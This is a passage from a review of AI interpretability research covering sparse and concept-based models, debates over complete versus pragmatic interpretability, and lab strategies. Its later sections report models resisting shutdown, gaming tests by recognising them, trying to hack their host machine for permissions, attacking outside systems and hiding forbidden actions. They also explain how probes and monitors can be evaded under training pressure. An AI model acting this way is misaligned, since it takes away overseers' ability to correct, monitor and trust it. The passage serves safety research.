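If nobody can find a readable form of a trained model, developers could train a different model that has one. This drops the requirement to leave the model unchanged, but it can make some parts of an explanation true by design, so researchers don't have to recover them afterwards. Rudin's advice to use readable models for important decisions is one example of this approach, and networks built from bilinear layers are another. Recent proposals for language models restrict the weights, the last step before the output, or what the activations contain.

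### Concept bottlenecks

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. These models first score concepts that people have chosen and labelled, then compute an answer from those scores alone. A bird classifier, for example, might score "hooked beak" and "webbed feet" and choose the species using a weighted sum of those scores. If it makes a mistake, a person can correct a score and see how the answer changes.

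A fixed list of concepts leaves out much of what a network needs, so a 2024 version for generative models added a second, unlabelled set of variables. A label can also describe only part of what its variable represents, even though the variable's effect on the answer is still easy to calculate. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender.

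### Forcing most weights to zero

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron takes input from every entry of the residual stream. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, November 2025) describes models trained so that each neuron takes input from only a few. After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. This limit discourages a model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

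The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. To find the circuit for a task, they gave each node (a neuron, an attention channel, or an entry that a layer reads or writes) an on/off switch. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value over the training text. They then trained the switches, without changing the model's weights, to keep as few nodes as possible while reaching a loss of 0.15. At that loss, the circuit typically gives the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

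One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes joined by nine nonzero weights, and it works in three steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and attend to it.
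3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the current position, where a positive value favours a double mark and a negative value a single one.

Suppose the second neuron's signal is 2 for a double mark and −2 for a single one, and the head gives the opening mark 90% of its attention. The head then outputs 1.8 or −1.8, and the sign determines whether the model predicts a double or single closing mark.

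A second circuit detects whether a list is nested inside another list and so needs two closing brackets. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Longer text dilutes this average, so two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did, even with all its nodes switched on. Correctly predicting this failure on unusual inputs is good evidence for the explanation.

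### What sparsity costs

At the same loss on ordinary code, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models. Removing only a circuit from a sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the model relies on that circuit.

But the researchers worked out only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Most of the surviving weights still have no short description. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a language model wrote a rule for when a given weight matters, and the researchers then deleted the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. A rule counted as good if it restored at least 75% of what the model lost without the weight, and did so on new text too. They found good rules for 15% of the nonzero MLP weights they sampled from OpenAI's sparse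 model. In another pair of models, they found them for 9.6% of the sampled weights in the sparse model and 1.5% in its dense counterpart.

Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making the model wider without adding nonzero weights improves both, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI processors are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers. An H100 processor can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks, but only about 60 trillion with the more flexible hardware that handles scattered weights.

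OpenAI's researchers therefore think weight-sparse models will probably never match the most capable models. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls it challenging to keep weight-sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### A language model with a concept list

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, built a much larger model by asking for less. In August 2026 they published a recipe that changes five stages of training:

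| Stage | Change | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Label passages with concepts from a fixed list | Give concepts a human meaning before training |
| Architecture | Put a concept module just before the output | Make each concept's contribution easy to calculate |
| Objective | Train the model to fill in hidden tokens | Let it learn what a missing word looks like |
| Losses | Penalise wrong concepts and overlap between concepts | Keep the labels accurate |
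| Evaluation | Measure interpretability as well as ability | Check that the concepts are doing the work |

The researchers made the list by having a language model tag 44 million passages, then grouping the tags into more than 33,000 concepts. A smaller model then labelled the training data. In a pilot study, people saw words typical of a concept and rated how well different labels fitted the words. The automatic labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for labels written by people.

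The concept module splits the model's final activation h into three parts:

h = k + u + e

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the labelled concepts, u is a similar sum for about three times as many unlabelled concepts, and e is the remainder. Since the unembedding only multiplies and adds, every token's score is also a sum of contributions from k, u and e. For example, a score of 5.0 for "oven" might consist of 2.1 from "baking", 0.9 from "kitchen equipment", 1.4 from unlabelled concepts and 0.6 from the remainder.

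The split is exact by definition, like the remainder in parameter decomposition, so its usefulness depends on how much the concepts cover. In the largest model, Steerling-8B, labelled and unlabelled concepts together account for about 88% of the total size of the contributions, but this figure doesn't show how much comes from labelled concepts alone. The split also explains only the last step. It would show that "baking" raised the score of "oven", but not how the layers before the concept module detected that the text was about baking. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that the whole model is understandable.

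The recipe offers two other kinds of attribution, with weaker guarantees. One measures how much an input word matters by comparing it with the mask that hides tokens during training. An ordinary language model isn't trained on hidden words, so its response to one may be meaningless. The method gradually changes the mask's vector into the word's vector and adds up the effects on the output. Training covers the mask and the word but not the blends between them, so these scores have a weaker guarantee than simply hiding the word.

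To connect an output with its training data, a search finds the most similar passages among about 11 billion. Madsen and colleagues point out that this measures similarity, not influence. The model might have given the same answer without being trained on the passages the search returns.

### How much ability the concept list costs

Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, while six open models of similar size averaged 57.8%, with individual averages ranging from 48.2% to 67.3%. After training to follow instructions, it fell further behind, scoring 33.6% compared with an average of 45.4% for five similar models.

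Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation and different data, so the gaps can't be attributed to interpretability alone. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained smaller models with and without the concept module, across a thousandfold range of computation. They concluded that the module has a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with computation, and that the loss in performance does not grow with scale. However, the smallest models with the module are at an unfair disadvantage because their concept lists are bigger than the rest of the network, which makes the fitted curves harder to interpret.

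All four interpretability measures improved with more computation, but later training can undo some of this improvement. When Steerling-8B was trained to follow instructions, the overlap score between its labelled and unlabelled concepts rose from 1.5 to 2.9 (lower is better).

### Making chosen facts easy to check

A smaller change is to train a model so that researchers can check particular claims about its activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, July 2026) proposes this as a remedy for false claims in NLA descriptions.

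Dingeto first tested whether reconstruction depends on individual claims. The test changes one claim to a false alternative and measures

effect of the claim = r(original description) − r(changed description)

where r is the quality of the reconstruction, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect. Suppose a description mentions a lawyer and scores 0.84, and changing "lawyer" to "dentist" lowers the score to 0.83. The effect is only 0.01, so the good score is hardly evidence that the text mentions a lawyer.

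For the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, about 2% of 1,517 specific claims had an effect above 0.05. The true share of claims that matter is probably higher, because the test misses many of them. In a control, a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

Dingeto also trained small NLAs on texts made from templates, so the truth of every claim was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor made little use of that wording. The released NLA's score held up when its explanations were paraphrased, which fits Denamganaï's finding that private codes are not that NLA's main problem.

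Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, adds simple linear classifiers to the model during training. Each classifier reads an activation and predicts a chosen fact, such as whether a particular word appeared recently in the text. The new training loss is

loss = language-modelling loss + w · classifiers' loss

where w sets how much the second term matters. This pushes the model to store the chosen facts in a form that a linear probe can read. To make sure the result doesn't depend on the original classifiers, Dingeto tests the model with newly trained probes.

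In the template experiments, RECAP raised the language-modelling loss by 0.001, and new NLAs described the chosen facts almost perfectly. With Pythia-160M and 64 chosen words, the loss rose by 0.010, too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20, so the model typically gave the right token 13% to 18% less probability.

New probes detected the chosen words with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. Only 44% to 46% of the words stated in the NLA's descriptions were true, up from about 6% without RECAP. Dingeto therefore recommends checking the descriptions against the probes.

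Someone has to choose the facts in advance, and words outside the chosen set were no easier to detect than before. The benefit also fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the classifiers stay in use. Most importantly, a probe can show that an activation contains a fact, but not that the model uses it. When Dingeto replaced the activations that held the chosen words, the model's behaviour barely changed.

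### Does a readable model explain the others?

The main objection to this work is that understanding a readable model doesn't explain the models people already use. Changing only the attention was enough to switch Zhong and colleagues' addition networks to a different algorithm, and setting 99.9% of the weights to zero is a far bigger change.

OpenAI's researchers reply that sparse and dense models may share circuit motifs, patterns that people could then look for in larger models. The long lists that caused mistakes in their sparse model also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. Sparse and dense models also predict the same tokens poorly, with about as much overlap as two dense models trained from different random starting values. These results are encouraging, but they are mostly evidence of similar behaviour rather than shared mechanisms.

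*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) directly compares circuits in dense and sparse versions of a model with about 416 million parameters. The conclusions depend on the method of comparison. The sparsest version keeps 10% of its weights, so it's much closer to an ordinary model than OpenAI's sparsest models are.

OpenAI's researchers also tried to connect a sparse model to a particular dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which convert the dense model's activations into the sparse model's at each layer and back. The converted activations had to match the real ones. A run that started in one model and finished in the other also had to give the dense model's predictions.

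The researchers tested the bridges on a dense model with four layers. For a string that opened with a double quotation mark, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark to the value it has for a single mark. They then converted this change and added it to the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

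These results show that the bridges can find information the dense model uses, but not that the dense model processes it through the same circuit as the sparse model. A bridged sparse model is a substitute for the dense model, so it raises the same doubts as a transcoder. Training also covered only runs that switch between the models once, although ten possible switching points would allow 1,024 ways to mix them.

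The researchers suggest using bridges for narrow but important subjects, such as deception or refusal, because explaining everything a leading model does would take too many resources. An explanation this narrow might fail on unusual inputs outside those subjects.

Replacing the opaque model with a readable one would fully answer the objection, because the readable model would be the one in use. Madsen and colleagues aim for this. A developer could also add RECAP's classifiers when training its next model. Of today's replacements, weight-sparse models can show the steps of a computation but cost far too much to run at scale, while Steerling-8B is affordable but leaves most of its computation unexplained.

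## Whether complete translation is worth pursuing

No existing method translates a large language model completely, and researchers disagree about whether to keep trying. The disagreement became public in December 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer whole networks. Leo Gao of OpenAI published a defence of that aim the same month. Both want to keep much more capable AI systems safe, but they disagree about how much of a model people have to understand to do it.

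### The case for understanding everything

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares most current methods to debugging a program by making it print messages. The programmer learns a little from each message, but can still infer the wrong cause from several of them. A debugger lets the programmer inspect the program as it runs, which often exposes unquestioned assumptions. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way, especially when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour. For example, an honest model and one secretly working against its developers may give the same answers in a test.

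Complete understanding might also remain useful after today's models are replaced. Developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working than those who know only that it works. Gao gives this a lot of weight because the most advanced future systems may look very different from current ones. Google DeepMind's team, however, expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models if they arrive soon, and points out that much interpretability work doesn't transfer well to new designs.

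Gao also argues that the field can measure its progress, because its strictest tests are so far from solved. The circuit that chooses between "John" and "Mary" in GPT-2, as described in 2022, included more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLP layers. OpenAI's sparse models handle behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. This comparison overstates the progress, because OpenAI trained the sparse models to be readable. Gao thinks the approach could lead to an interpretable GPT-1, a model from 2018.

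Lucius Bushnaq, one of the developers of parameter decomposition, thinks it is too early to worry about how long a complete description would be. A 17th-century scholar puzzled by a Toyota Corolla would need to learn how a combustion engine works rather than read a list of the car's plates and cables. People are in a similar position with language models, because nobody knows how to write a program that talks as well as a language model without training it. Bushnaq would like a sketch of such a program.

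An illuminating sketch of how models work might be achievable even if a complete translation is not. But there may be no such sketch to find if a model consists mostly of small rules with no common principle. A sketch would also do little to rule out hidden behaviour, because knowing how models generally work doesn't tell you whether somebody has tampered with a particular one.

### Signals that stop working

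Another argument for the ambitious goal is that partial methods fail once developers rely on them in training. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* illustrates this with a three-neuron model that represents cats as the direction (0.8, 0, 0.35). A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by the matching number in this direction and adds the results, so it gives 0.64 + 0.12 = 0.76 when the activation represents cats.

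Suppose developers penalise the model during training whenever the probe's score is high. If representing cats still helps the model with its task, training can move the concept to a new direction, such as (−0.35, 0, 0.8). The probe's score is then −0.28 + 0.28 = 0. Once the later layers have adjusted, the model can use the concept as before, and the developers can no longer detect it.

A reply to Gao's post argues that this limits how useful any partial method can be. Using the signal to choose between ways of training a model still encourages evasion, though more slowly than training against the signal directly. With a full account of what the network computes, developers could instead find and correct the cause of a bad behaviour.

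The argument is strong when developers train against a signal and much weaker when they only look at it. It also counts against translations that are almost complete. Zhuo and colleagues' best dictionary left 27% of the variance unexplained, and training could push a penalised computation into that remainder. A translation would avoid this problem only if it left no remainder, or if somebody had shown that the remainder couldn't do much.

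### More detail than a person can hold

The most serious objection to Gao's goal is in another reply to the post. A capable model contains so much of the world's detail that nobody could keep it all in mind. A weaker goal would be for a person to be able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. But to be certain of the answer, the person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which requires knowledge of the whole model. If we accept good evidence instead of certainty, it's unclear why we should still call the goal ambitious.

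A complete translation would have too much detail for one person to hold in mind, but that doesn't matter much. No one can hold the whole Linux kernel in mind either, yet its many programmers understand it between them. This works partly because most pieces of the kernel affect one another only in limited ways. In a transformer, all the layers share the residual stream, so it's much harder to consider one piece alone.

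Still, we can sometimes rule out interference from parts we don't understand. Suppose a model scores its answer 5 points above every alternative, and we understand the parts responsible for this lead. If each of 100 other parts can change the lead by at most 0.01, together they can change it by at most 1, so they can't change the answer. With 1,000 such parts, the maximum change is 10, and we can't guarantee the answer even if their effects nearly always cancel. Gross and colleagues had this problem with a one-layer model. The objection doesn't prove that guarantees are impossible, but nobody knows how to get one for a large model without examining almost all of it.

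In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce terabytes of weights to an explanation short enough for a person to work with. A short explanation would leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks are. They compare neural networks to the weather and the brain, where huge numbers of weak connections produce behaviour that no single part explains. Just as meteorologists don't trace individual molecules, they want researchers to study models from the top down, through patterns of activity across many neurons.

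They also point to a poor track record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performs one task. The parts the researchers identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

The comparison with the weather works only for some questions. Forecasters can ignore individual molecules because the differences between them average out. This doesn't happen with a backdoor, which may depend on a few components that are inactive on almost every input, so a description of general patterns could easily leave it out. The point about unusual cases is right, but it also applies to top-down summaries.

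### Judging methods by useful tasks

Google DeepMind changed course partly because its researchers were disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including their own. Sparse autoencoders still made significant errors, and there was no sign that the errors would go away. Networks can also compensate when researchers remove a part, which can make an important part look unimportant. And models increasingly hold long conversations and use tools, which makes the full process much more complicated than a single prediction.

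The team now starts with a problem that matters for safety and chooses a "proxy task", a test on current models that shows whether a method helps with that problem. It tries simple methods, such as prompting and linear probes, before complicated ones. It regrets spending much of 2024 on making sparse autoencoders (SAEs) more accurate and sparser, because it was unclear whether a smaller error meant they were more useful.

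Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers at Anthropic used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for this recognition and subtracted it from the model's activations, which raised the rate to about 8%. They understood what was happening in the model only very incompletely, and SAEs did no better than the pair of prompts.

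This was useful, but it doesn't establish the true rate. The true rate may be higher than 8% if the model still recognised some of the tests, or lower if subtracting the direction caused some of the misbehaviour, which could happen if the direction also contained concepts related to misbehaviour. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened here, but considers it an important possibility to check.

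Sometimes researchers don't need to look inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, it always complied. But as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges, some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same change, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

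*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that pragmatic interpretability has to compete with methods that never look inside a model, so work survives if it scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. A reply to Google DeepMind's post similarly argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Google DeepMind accepts that undirected research might produce the most important discoveries, and thinks some of the field should pursue it. But it expects that too many researchers would choose it because they enjoy it.

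### Which uses need a complete account

How complete an explanation has to be depends on what people want to do with it, and on whether they can check it in some other way:

| Use | What people need | How they can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faulty training data | A lead worth following | Search the data |
| Explaining a suspicious test result | A factor they can change | Change it and repeat the test |
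| Monitoring a model in use | Warnings that are right often enough | Investigate the warnings |
| Predicting behaviour on new kinds of input | The right mechanism for that behaviour | Try some of those inputs |
| Ruling out hidden behaviour | An account of everything that could cause it | No complete check |

An unreliable lead can still be useful if it is easy to check. Many of an NLA's claims are false, but an NLA still helped Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trace Claude's Russian answers to faulty training examples, because they could check its claims by searching the training data.

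A clue to what is causing a problem can be too little to fix it. Astral Codex Ten describes how Claude Mythos Preview sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to get more permissions. SAE features for security risks and unsafe code were active when it did this, so Anthropic's researchers tried blocking those features. The model became even more aggressive, because it had been using them to recognise risky actions and avoid them. The features' labels seem to have been right, but they didn't show what the model was using the features for.

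Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, supports aiming for less than complete translation when monitoring models. According to Wiblin's summary of a July 2025 interview, detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people get by, as long as they combine it with other methods.

Suppose a monitor checks a model three times while the model is planning something harmful. If the monitor can detect the relevant concept and its mistakes are independent, it will miss the plan all three times in one case out of 1,000. If the concept is among the 10% the monitor can't detect, it will miss the plan however many times it checks. This gap may be tolerable if the undetectable concepts are a random sample, but not if training has pushed harmful plans into the part of the computation nobody can read.

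*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes networks as having some legible structure and a long tail of messy rules. It accepts ignoring the tail or bounding its effects. This is sensible for explaining common behaviour, but a backdoor could be in the tail. Ignoring the tail would then miss the backdoor, while a reliable bound on the tail's effects could be enough.

### If AI systems do the research

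AI systems could make a complete account much faster to produce. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. If a person needed ten minutes to describe each one, the work would take 5 million hours, or about 2,500 working years. AI agents could write the descriptions instead, but at 20 words each, reading them would still take a person about 40,000 hours, or a team of 20 about a year. These estimates leave out how the features affect one another, and 30 million features form about 450 trillion pairs.

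More labour also doesn't guarantee better explanations. Even in OpenAI's sparse model, automatically written rules explained only 15% of the sampled MLP weights well. One person who replied to Gao nevertheless sees automation as a reason to continue, and suggests judging a line of research by whether it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire takes the most optimistic view, arguing that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Researchers could then study a network directly, with experiments "at agentic scale", instead of training a dictionary first. A well-known neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars, which many researchers took as evidence of superposition. According to *Media Monitor*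 (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata thinks it responds to a V shape found in both. Improvements to the architecture made 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

*Media Monitor* also reports two objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results only partly support Cammarata, because the neurons they studied were easy to interpret only when highly active. Even a correct label for every neuron would not explain how the neurons work together.

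People could also leave the reading to AI systems and ask them questions, but they would be depending on systems they don't fully understand to explain another one. This already happens in investigations. After OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators had so much evidence that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

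Automated research is easiest to trust when a simple program can check the result. If a compact proof passes the check, it is valid even if the agent that found it is unreliable. Weaker tests are riskier because agents can try huge numbers of explanations until one gets a good score for the wrong reason. Méloux and colleagues found many conflicting explanations with perfect scores even in a tiny network.

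If agents found such a proof for a large model, people would have to understand what it established and why the checker was reliable, but not how the model works. The proof could rule out a precisely defined behaviour, though "never lies" would be hard to define precisely. A biologist also couldn't use a proof that nobody can follow to find out what a network has learned about proteins.

### Where the main groups stand in late 2026

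Anthropic has moved closer to Google DeepMind's position. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. Over the past year, it has shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

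One reason to pursue complete translation is that models' written reasoning may become less useful for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Axios reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic, wrote in September that auditing models was getting really hard and would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

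Google DeepMind has kept to its pragmatic approach. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe probes that help detect misuse of Gemini, investigations of suspicious behaviour, and agents that compare models before and after a change. They also want to use interpretability to prepare for models whose written reasoning people can no longer monitor. They expect to rely next on AI control then, which aims to limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned.

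OpenAI's position is less clear, because Gao's post was a personal opinion. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed a possible acquisition or partnership with Goodfire. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

Goodfire continues to pursue detailed accounts of networks, including through parameter decomposition. Its *Intentional design* describes interpretability as the key to steering how models are trained. Using interpretability this way would put its methods under optimization pressure, which can make a signal stop working if it captures only part of what the network computes.
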